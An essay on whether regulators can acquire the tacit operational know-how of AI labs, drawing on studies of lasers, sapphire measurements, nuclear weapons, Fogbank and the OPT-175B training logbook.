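# Operational judgement about deployed AI systems: what AI labs learn by running models, and whether regulators can learn it too

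## Operational judgement and the kinds of tacit knowledge

Operational judgement is the skill of deciding what to do about a running system when measurements are incomplete and time is short. Power-plant operators have it, and so do the engineers at AI labs, the companies that develop and serve the most capable general-purpose AI models. These engineers decide whether to interrupt a training run that has started to go wrong, whether a new model is fit for release, and what to change when users begin to get worse answers. They have written some of their know-how into manuals and software, and they keep some of it secret. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, or cannot. A government that wants to oversee AI labs has to work out how much of this know-how it needs and how it could get it.

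In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued that government should leave AI regulation to the companies because nobody outside the industry knew enough to set "reasonable boundaries" for AI (Fortune, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, 2023). "There's no one in the government that can get it right," he told NBC's *Meet the Press*.

Sitaraman and Eyre, policy researchers at Vanderbilt University, quoted that remark in a paper on government AI capacity and replied that such people already worked in government. They pointed to the US Digital Service, which repairs government software and had 215 employees in January 2022, to an in-house technology consultancy called 18F, and to the Presidential Innovation Fellows, technologists who join agencies for a year or two. They argued that the problem was that government had far too few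 such people and coordinated them badly. Their reply is fair but incomplete. The Digital Service made its name by redesigning websites and updating the Medicare payment system, and Sitaraman and Eyre themselves thought AI was a small part of its expertise. Even officials who understand machine learning may never have kept a large model running for the public.

Much has changed since then. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and the European Union opened its AI Office the following year. In the United States, the Digital Service became the US DOGE Service in January 2025, and the General Services Administration closed 18F that March. The labs have also become more secretive. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the companies published most of their research until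 perhaps five years earlier and now release very little. He also doubted that government could soon match the companies' technical competence, given what the companies pay. Some governments therefore have more people who could understand the labs' research, but the labs publish less of it.

### From training run to daily service

A large language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. During pretraining, software feeds the network text one batch at a time. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of progress is the loss, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct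 token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is e⁻², or about 13.5 per cent.

The training curve plots the loss against the number of training steps. It normally falls steeply and then ever more slowly, but on a large run it may suddenly jump. The jump may subside on its own or mark the start of a collapse, and it may come from a damaged batch of text or a faulty chip. Engineers can wait, go back to a saved copy of the model and skip the suspect text, or make the parameter updates smaller, but nobody can compute the right choice from the curve alone. Waiting may keep thousands of chips busy training a ruined model, and going back throws away work that may have been sound.

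In post-training, the next stage, staff train the model further on examples of good answers and on scores that people or other models give to its replies. They usually end up with several candidate versions, which they test on standard problems and try to provoke into harmful behaviour. They often also compare versions by trying them on a small share of users. One version is rarely best on every test. It may write better code but refuse more harmless requests, so someone has to decide which defects matter and whether another two weeks of testing would find anything new.

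After release, the lab runs many copies of the model at once. Software routes each request to a copy, other software picks each token from the model's probabilities, and engineers keep altering both to save time and memory. Once the system is under load, meaning that it is serving real users at full scale, faults can appear that no test revealed. These are hard to tell from noise because the model can give different replies to the same prompt. Suppose a lab checks 400 replies and normally finds 90 per cent of them acceptable. The standard error of that figure is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 89 per cent could easily be due to chance. But at ten million requests a day, a real one-point fall means 100,000 more bad replies daily. The engineers can check a larger sample, but if the fault is real, users keep getting bad replies in the meantime.

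### Eight engineers and a closed shop

John Allspaw studied this kind of judgement at the online marketplace Etsy for his master's thesis at Lund University, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015). He wanted to know which rules of thumb engineers use when a service fails in a way its designers had not imagined. A two-part summary, also called *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the timeline of the failure he studied. At 1.06 pm on 4 December 2014, in the holiday shopping season, people at Etsy noticed that the personalised homepage was showing everyone a generic list of popular items. Twelve minutes later someone saw that one request, which filled a sidebar on the page, had slowed sharply. The engineers debated switching the sidebar off. They suspected a module that featured a particular shop, then dropped that idea and suspected one that displayed posts from the company blog.

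The second guess was right. A blog post linked to a shop that had closed, and the error message for the missing shop bypassed the cache of stored answers, so every page view set off a full new request. The engineers unpublished the post, and by 2.15 pm they had the sidebar running again without the blog module.

Allspaw reconstructed the hour from chat transcripts, alerts, the times of code changes and logs of the graphs the engineers had viewed, then interviewed the engineers using these records as prompts. Eight engineers had worked through five hypotheses. They mostly worked to stabilise the site, leaving full recovery for later. They decided by consensus whether to intervene in the live system, and twice they deployed a change before the automated tests had finished.

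He found four rules of thumb. The first is to look for a recent change to the software. If no change fits, the second is to widen the search to anything that might contribute. The third is to choose among directions by their resemblance to a memorable or recent failure. The fourth is to trust a colleague's review more than automated tests when changing code in a hurry. Anyone can learn these rules in a minute, but they would be of little help to a newcomer, because the third works only for someone who already has past failures to compare with the present one, and the fourth only for someone who knows which colleague to ask. The rules also trade thoroughness for speed. The background half of the summary, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), describes two ways such shortcuts go wrong: people fix on one idea and ignore contrary signals, or they hop between ideas without exploring any in depth.

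One outage at one web shop is limited evidence, but engineers elsewhere describe the same conditions. Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026) lists what makes software incidents hard: every minute of downtime costs money, the damage can change quickly while people work on it, and nobody understands the whole system because separate teams own its parts. A language model adds a difficulty that Etsy's engineers did not face, because a model with a subtle fault may keep producing fluent text and no error, whereas their closed shop produced an error code.

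### What makes knowledge tacit

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that we can know more than we can tell. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, retells Polanyi's example of a carpenter who attends to the nail and has only a subsidiary awareness of the hammer. Polanyi thought all knowledge has such a tacit side. When a traveller describes a journey in a letter, for example, the friend who reads it must draw on his own experience to understand it. Later writers on management, following Ikujiro Nonaka, treated tacit and explicit knowledge as separate and supposed that a firm could convert one into the other. If they are right, a lab could in principle write down everything it knows and give it to a regulator, but if Polanyi is right, even a complete file would be useful only to officials with enough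 experience to understand it.

The sociologist Harry Collins made the idea more usable by asking why a given piece of knowledge cannot be passed on in writing. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) examines a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. A Moscow group had reported extraordinarily high values for some 20 years, and no Western laboratory could reproduce them. In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow group reproduced the result only in June 1999, after he had returned and worked beside them for another week. Collins had earlier found much the same among builders of lasers. He listed five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on through such visits. The right-hand column gives illustrative examples from AI work.

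| Kind (Collins, 2001) | Why it does not travel on paper | Example from an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | The holders could state it but keep it back, or a journal has no room for it | A lab treats its recipe for filtering and mixing training text as a trade secret |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realise what the other party needs to hear, and the other party does not know what to ask | Engineers always check that a test ran on the same software that users get; an outsider reading the scores never thinks to ask |
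| Ostensive knowledge | Words and pictures fail where pointing or demonstrating works | A senior engineer points at a live training curve and shows a newcomer which wobble to worry about |
| Unrecognised knowledge | The expert does something that matters without knowing that it matters | A team always restarts its servers in a certain order and has never asked why this prevents trouble |
| Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge | People do it without knowing how, as they form sentences in their native language | A reviewer reads twenty replies and senses that the model's tone has shifted, but cannot name the cue |

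A law that compels disclosure helps with the first row. It helps with the second only if officials know what to ask for, and it doesn't help with the last two, because people can't disclose knowledge they don't realize they have. Collins also described how such knowledge stops being a problem. Contact between people reveals hidden details, scientists explain habits that nobody had understood, or a skill spreads from person to person while remaining unspoken. Sometimes people build the whole procedure into a machine. AI labs can do this easily, because an engineer's habit of rolling back a bad training step can become a few lines of code.

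Nine years later, Collins (2010) classified tacit knowledge again, this time by what prevents people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of relations between people, such as when they keep secrets or misjudge what others need to know. Somatic tacit knowledge resides in the body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. The publisher's description of the book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, gives the example of cycling, where balance is somatic and the ability to cope with traffic is partly collective.

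Most of the 2001 list is relational knowledge, so in principle someone could write it down. In practice that may never happen, and Commoncog, a site about business expertise, predicts that some relational knowledge will always stay tacit. Somatic knowledge probably matters little in screen work, apart from a trained eye for graphs. Collective knowledge matters more, since the standard for an acceptable chatbot answer depends on what users currently find helpful, rude or alarming. Philosophers have disputed the scheme. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that Collins confuses knowledge with the things it can be about, because he defines explicit knowledge by the strings of symbols that convey it. The rough sorting is still useful to a regulator, who would need legal powers to obtain a lab's secrets and time alongside its staff to learn their habits.

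### Understanding a field without practising it

A regulator may not need all of an engineer's expertise. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise that people usually acquire together. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a specialist field's work, while interactional expertise is the ability to discuss and judge that work competently without being able to do it. Collins had noticed interactional expertise in himself. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with physicists searching for gravitational waves than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. By his own account, he could not do a calculation or help build the apparatus, but he could take part competently in technical discussions.

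Collins (2016) describes a test of this in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the paired answers, with the names disguised, and tried to pick out the sociologist. Seven could not tell, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

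The test was small, and its rules favoured him. It allowed no mathematical questions, on the grounds that physicists do not calculate when they sit in meetings or referee papers. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* thought this badly wrong. He also argued that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who had merely learned the language, because the experience of doing physics carries over. By the same argument, perhaps an AI regulator should prefer a good software engineer from a bank to a policy analyst who has spent years talking to AI labs.

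In Collins's second test, in 2015, he and several others answered eight new questions, and four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32. Specialists in the field averaged 27 and Collins got 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the specialists averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17. Closeness to the specialist community mattered more than general training in physics. Two physicists from more distant specialties also marked the answers. One gave nearly random marks. The other separated the specialists from Collins more sharply than any other marker did, which Collins found puzzling and tentatively attributed to style. The test had too few participants and markers to settle whether an outsider who has learned a field's language can also judge work in that field, or only talk about it.

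The tests give clearer evidence on how long such expertise lasts. By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year. He marked the physicists down on one question about noise in underground detectors, then found after many inquiries that his own answer had been correct a decade earlier but physicists had since changed their view. A short conversation could fix a mistake like that, and he was more concerned about losing his sense of whom to believe. In two days of email about a newly detected signal, he counted 45 people writing and roughly knew 20 of them. He estimated that a few years before he would have known about 40. Collins and Evans (2015) suggest in *Expertise Revisited I* that people gradually lose their command of a practice's language when they lose touch with practitioners' conversations. Gravitational-wave physics changed slowly by the standards of AI labs, so an official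 who left a lab two years ago may already be giving outdated answers.

### Is it tacit, or has nobody paid to write it down?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) doubted that there is as much tacit knowledge as people say. In Kimble's account, they set aside knowledge that nobody could ever articulate as not very interesting and concentrated on knowledge that people could articulate but do not. Some of it was once written in a manual that the group now knows so well that nobody opens it, and an observer who sees no manual wrongly concludes that the knowledge is tacit. In other cases, no dispute has forced the group to spell out its procedures. Whether people codify their know-how, meaning turn it into documents, tests, software or procedures that others can use, depends on the costs and benefits they see.

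The argument is partly encouraging when applied to AI labs. A lab has no reason to count the benefit to a regulator when it decides what to write down, so it will record less than the public would want. A legal duty to keep records gives it a reason to record more. But labs also have a reason to avoid written records, because rivals can copy them.

Keeping the documents up to date is the harder problem. Kimble points out that a manual for a stable process is well worth the effort of writing it, while one for a changing set of skills needs constant revision. An AI lab that replaces its models and serving software every few months would have to keep revising its manual. He also gives the example of the photocopier firm Xerox, which recorded how it thought the work should be done and missed workarounds that later proved vital. Citing Paul Duguid, he adds that a manual that explained everything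 would need another manual to explain its terms. Cowan and his colleagues are probably right about much of what lab engineers have never written down, but they give less reason to think that a regulator could rely on the documents alone.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care offer a good test of the economists' view. Some of them could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but could not at first tell researchers how. The researchers took them back through particular cases and extracted a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature, and later built a training course on them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes the case. Kahneman was known for exposing the errors of experts, and Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected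 to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed.

### When an engineer's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something in memory. It can work only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice and good feedback. Fires and sick infants are regular enough to offer such cues, but share prices are not. People cannot judge an intuition by how confident they feel, because a baseless hunch feels the same as a sound one. Some environments even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was making his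 predictions come true by spreading the disease.

AI operations meet these conditions unevenly. An engineer who repairs a serving fault usually learns within the hour whether the repair worked, and over a year sees many faults, some of which resemble one another. These are good conditions for learning, at least for faults that show up in the measurements. The conditions for learning to read training curves are middling. A bad step may become apparent within hours, and engineers can practise on small, cheap models, but few people have managed many of the largest runs, and each new run is larger than the ones they learned on.

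Labs learn least from release decisions. These decisions are infrequent, and the harm from a bad one may come slowly or fall on people who never report it. A lab that holds a model back does not find out what would have happened if it had released it. A team that trains its models to do well on some measure and then uses the same measure to choose among them will find its choices confirmed every time, much as the physician did. Labs also get almost no feedback on their judgements about rare disasters.

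Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for this pattern, in which the same professional is skilled at some parts of the job and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. This weakens Schmidt's argument for deferring to AI companies on where the limits of the technology should lie. The people who run AI models have earned trust when they diagnose a failing service, but neither experience nor feedback gives much support to their intuitions about those limits.

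### What a regulator must do and what it must only judge

A regulator has to make some decisions itself. It must decide how much risk the public should bear, a political question on which experience with training runs gives no one special authority. It must also decide what evidence a lab has to produce, when to disbelieve that evidence, and whether to order a model out of service. It probably also needs a limited kind of contributory expertise, in testing models. Officials who have run evaluations themselves know how much a small change in the set-up can affect a score, so they know what to ask when a lab presents its own scores.

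After a failure, someone outside the company should be able to read the postmortem, the written account of the failure, its causes and its repair, and see whether the engineers looked in sensible places or stopped at the first explanation that fitted. Interactional expertise may be enough for that. A regulator does not need to read training curves better than the lab does, or to repair a fault under load. Etsy's outage was over in about an hour, and an official who did not know that system could only have got in the way.

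A regulator can judge a lab by its results only where those results are visible. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which outsiders can see how productive an expert is but can learn the expert's methods only by working alongside them. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding. It fits serving faults fairly well, since anyone can count the hours of disruption. Release decisions fit it poorly because their results arrive late or never, so a regulator has to examine the reasoning behind them.

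All of this requires officials to spend time close to the labs and keep renewing that contact, whether government hires lab staff, borrows them, posts inspectors on site or relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with some internal access. This contact risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the interests or sharing the outlook of the firms it oversees, even without bribery. The Glasgow physicists came to believe the Moscow results after a few days in the Russian laboratory, before they had seen a high measurement, because they had watched careful people at work. They turned out to be right. Collins writes of his own years among the physicists that he "got to like them and like their project." An official who comes to feel the same way about an AI lab may have to tell its staff to withdraw a model, while Collins never had to forbid the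 physicists anything.

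## Lasers and nuclear weapons: know-how that documents did not carry

If documents contained everything an engineer knows, a regulator could learn it by reading. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), one of the earliest studies of people trying to learn a difficult technique from documents, traced how the skill of building a type of laser spread from Canada to Britain.

### A laser that nobody built from paper

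The TEA laser ("transversely excited atmospheric") runs on carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Gas at higher pressure can give a more powerful beam, but the laser needs an electric discharge that glows evenly, and at higher pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. It sent them across the tube instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. Origin had a working model early in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment was cheap, at roughly £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

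In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser: a defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon, another government laboratory and five university departments. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. Each laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff.

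Most of the British groups got their help from Grimbledon, which was well ahead of the universities and had little to fear from them. One university department had a former colleague there and introduced others. The only Scottish department had no such contacts in England, so it learned from American scientists who came from the same research group as one of its members. Four of the twelve links that Collins mapped involved someone working at the other laboratory for a time. The contact also had to be someone who had built the laser. People described two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built it, and both failed.

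Some of this was plain secrecy. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Several laboratories answered visitors' questions politely but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. One group let Collins see apparatus that it had kept from a visiting scientist, presumably because Collins was not a competitor. A regulator does not compete with AI labs either, but unlike Collins, it can punish them.

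The builders could not have explained everything even if they had wanted to, because they did not fully understand the laser themselves. One said he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. This lack of understanding made the electrodes of one version seem harder to make than they were. The source laboratory supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well. Collins thought that better contact between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

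A correct diagram can also mislead. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins says the laser's circuit diagram shows a capacitor joined to the top electrode. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, but this makes the lead too long and its inductance too high, so the laser fails. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

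In a follow-up paper of 1975, Collins and the physicist R. G. Harrison described how Harrison struggled to get a second TEA laser working even though he had already built one. Visiting a successful laboratory, or even having succeeded before, therefore improves the chance of success but does not guarantee it.

Collins did not claim that the case was typical. He had picked a new experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he acknowledged that somebody might one day build the laser from publications. By the time he wrote, one journal had printed unusually full instructions, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow them first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

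### The sapphire dispute

Everyone agreed that the TEA laser worked, but some Western physicists doubted the Moscow group's result with the sapphire crystals that Collins studied in the 1990s. They disputed the crystals' quality factor, Q. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of its vibration halves every Q ln 2 / (πf) seconds. These crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At the Moscow figure of 400 million, the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve, compared with less than five minutes at the best Western figure of about 50 million.

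The Russians' book on their methods had been available in English since 1985 but had not settled the matter. It mentioned coating the thread that held the crystal with a fatty film, such as pork fat, but it could not convey how much to use, and the visiting Russian sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear. He also used a very short thread, which wasted fewer trials, and kept adjusting the set-up for days after the reading was steady enough for the Glasgow physicists to accept. They eventually measured a Q above 100 million with him, and one of them then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

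Collins therefore suggested that scientists publish how many attempts a result took, how long each attempt lasted and how often they still fail now that they know how to do it. Others trying to repeat the result would then know whether ten failures meant the claim was false or only that they had hardly started. Some published logs of AI training runs come close to this, and a regulator could ask for such a record without requesting any trade secrets.

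### Copying the bomb

Builders of nuclear weapons had far more money than the laser builders, and some had stolen plans. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge still mattered a great deal. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories about unclassified matters, and compared the interviews with the histories of several national programmes. A version of the article is a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

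In 1942 the physics of an atomic bomb looked nearly complete. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most worked on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as casting explosives without bubbles and setting them off at many points at once.

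Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and some had detailed information about how to make one. The chapter gives these dates:

| Programme | Began | First explosion | Help with design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they compiled from memory |
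| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Shredded but legible papers left behind by Soviet designers |

Every later programme took longer than the first. The British, who had the most personal contact, took a year longer than the Soviet team, which had only documents, so the dates do not show that personal contact saved time. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the British delay partly to smaller resources and to other government bodies that would not release skilled staff. They also admit that each country had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken.

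The work the teams had to do is better evidence than the time they took. The Soviet project's leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that his people had to repeat "all the same calculations and experiments" despite the material from Fuchs. They needed new methods for making large, even castings of explosive, and Khariton had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer as his deputy. The British knew what the parts of the bomb were but often not how to make them. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, and they filled the gaps with PVC tape. In 1944 they had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon itself.

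Iraq had a thorough collection of published research, relevant computer programs, and furnaces and presses bought from Western companies, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. One reason was a shortage of skilled people. Another was that Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, which pushed Iraq towards the harder route of separating uranium.

### Judgement that fades

In interviews, the weapons designers described work closer to that of an AI lab. American designers used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines to predict what a weapon would do. One said that the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield was "pretty good". Designers learned from experience which parts of a program to trust, and senior colleagues who had seen many tests reviewed the younger ones' results. They said a newcomer needed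 five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

Designers also had to judge small defects. In the late 1980s, factories sent them 150 to 200 reports a month on each type of weapon, asking whether a nicked or scratched part was still usable. No rule settled these questions in advance, and testing every part would have cost too much.

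This led MacKenzie and Spinardi to their best-known claim, that nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one. The drawings and the physics would survive, but people who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover much of the craft. They thought this might require a gap of about two generations, but did not predict that it would happen. They also conceded that the new builders would have the great advantage of knowing that a bomb works. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

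The American designers had a motive to exaggerate the importance of their judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and they could argue against one by saying that only tests maintain that judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but note that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. The evidence from the British and Soviet workshops also does not depend on what American designers wanted in the 1990s. MacKenzie and Spinardi worry more that their interviewees had mostly designed sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, because a cruder bomb may need much less judgement.

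### Fogbank

The United States has since lost and regained the know-how to make Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, closed the production plant in the 1990s and later dismantled all but a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, began a programme to renew the W76 and found that it no longer knew how to make the material. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

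The NNSA saw the risk and planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, learn from the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case both failed. The new plant started about a year late, which halved the time for practice. The agency stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other programmes and resumed it the next year, but did less there than it had planned. It dropped the substitute early on because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again, although an internal review of an earlier warhead had warned against that assumption.

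In March 2007 the final batches from the new plant turned out to be faulty. A 2009 article in the Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained why. One of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that Fogbank needed to form properly. The old process had left the impurity in, but the new plant purified the ingredient more thoroughly and removed it. The original makers had not known that they depended on the impurity. This was what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge, so interviewing every retired worker might not have revealed it. A full record of what went into the old batches might at least have given investigators something to compare with the new ones.

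The first renewed warhead came a year late, in September 2008. Only $22 million of the extra $69 million went on fixing Fogbank production, according to GAO, though accounts often attribute the whole sum to lost know-how. Another $23 million went on the substitute material and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for arms reduction, read the report as evidence of bad management and rejected the idea that the country had lost its technical expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico likewise thought that making Fogbank again had only needed some attention.

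They have a point, since a plant that opened on time would have left another year to find the fault. But management does not explain why the agency needed two years of practice to make something it had made before, or why a cleaner ingredient ruined the batch. By August 2009 the NNSA was calling the new Fogbank as good as the original or better, in answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted.

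### Late, but not lost

Most of these efforts succeeded. British physicists built their lasers, Glasgow measured its sapphire, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all exploded a bomb, and the NNSA made Fogbank again. Skilled people with enough money and a reason to persist could usually recover what the documents left out, so a lack of tacit knowledge seems to make such work harder rather than impossible. A bomb also requires more than know-how. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and capable institutions among the other requirements.

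This may take too long for a regulator, though. Fogbank stayed the same during the year the NNSA spent fixing its problems with the material, but AI models change in less time than that.

All these people were trying to make something, and judging can be easier than making. GAO's auditors could not have made Fogbank, but they read the project plans, interviewed staff, toured the plants and found that the project had started late and neglected its pilot plant. But they did this after the failure, when the NNSA already knew something had gone wrong.

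The same report describes a failure of oversight during the NNSA's renewal of another weapon, the B61 bomb. Air Force officials told GAO that the Air Force officer responsible for reviewing the bomb's design and testing lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job. The NNSA departed substantially from the agreed test plan, and the Air Force raised no concerns until most of the tests were over and production was about to start. The officer needed to know enough about testing to notice that some tests were missing, but he didn't need to know how to build a B61.

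A government could try to avoid the problem by doing the work itself, as the United States does with nuclear weapons. The state owns the laboratories and plants, so it doesn't have to ask a company for access. But it kept only the skills it continued to use or paid to maintain. The $24 million for the idle assembly plant covered one year, including practice for the technicians. A public laboratory that trained one large AI model and then stopped would probably have to relearn much of the work a few years later, on different machines. To keep the skill, it would have to keep training models and serving them to real users, and someone outside the laboratory would still have to check its work, as GAO did for the NNSA.

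## Training very large models: what the published logbooks record

In May 2022 Meta released a language model called OPT-175B, along with the 114-page log its engineers had kept while training it, which includes the failed attempts. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta announced that it was releasing all its notes on the model's development, and it later said it hoped they would help newcomers to the field. Unlike the makers of the first TEA laser, Meta wanted outsiders to be able to follow its work, so its logbook is a better test of how much know-how a document can convey.

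### Nine weeks with OPT-175B

Meta designed OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, to match OpenAI's GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a run on 992 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, university course notes that quote the logbook, the team had about a thousand GPUs for three months, and the logbook includes a warning that leaving them idle cost $2,500 an hour. The engineers had no time to search thoroughly for good settings, and settings that worked on small models did not always suit the large one, so they ended up following other teams' published settings as closely as they could.

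A bug in the code for tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic of a single network layer among several GPUs, wasted some early runs. The engineers watched the measurements from run 11, the first full-scale attempt, decided that it had major problems and started a new series, run 12.

The logbook repeatedly records broken machines. One entry reads "Node failure at ~1950 steps", where a node is one computer in the cluster, and another reads "We need to swap out 68." A single failed node stopped the whole run because the GPUs depend on one another's results. For a manual restart, engineers ran diagnostic tests, removed the nodes that failed them and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts in two months and more than 100 replaced machines. They estimated from the difference that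 software had restarted the run at least 70 more times.

Training lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, and estimates of the lost time vary. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, uses the amount of arithmetic the model needed and the speed of the machines to estimate that they did useful work 52 to 59 per cent of the time. Bauer, Bode and colleagues, citing the logbook, count 18 of 54 days as spent on errors. At $2,500 an hour, 18 days cost a little over $1 million.

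### When the loss diverged

Sometimes the loss rose and did not come back down, which engineers call divergence. At each training step, the software computes the gradient g, a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then changes the parameters by roughly −ηg, where η is the learning rate. If this change is too large, the gradient at the new parameter values may be even larger, and the next step makes the problem worse.

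OPT's engineers noticed that two other measurements tended to go wrong at the same time: the outputs of the network's last layer grew sharply, and the loss scale crashed towards zero. The loss scale is a factor by which the software multiplies the loss so that tiny gradients do not round to zero in 16-bit arithmetic. The software cuts this factor whenever the gradients become too large to represent, so a collapse means that this keeps happening.

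The engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They chose checkpoints where the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and the last layer's outputs shrank once training resumed. They presumably had to restart from a checkpoint to find out whether it met the second condition. Early in the run they also lowered the limit on the size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.3. If the length of the gradient g exceeds the limit c, the software multiplies g by c/‖g‖, which shortens the step without changing its direction.

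Zhang and colleagues tried other changes on the live run. They switched to a simpler rule for updating the parameters, but progress levelled off and they switched back. Resetting the loss scale fixed some divergences but not others. A newer version of the training software made the last layer more stable and the run faster. A reader can copy these remedies, but Zhang and colleagues had no theory of what caused the divergences, so they could not work out how far to lower the learning rate next time.

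Google had similar trouble in 2022 with PaLM, a model of 540 billion parameters that took about two months to train. HITY Workshop's *HITY Protocol*, which includes notes on a talk about PaLM, describes periodic spikes in the loss that seemed to coincide with particular batches of text. The engineers got past the spike by stopping the run, returning to a point before the batch and skipping it, although they did not know why those batches caused trouble.

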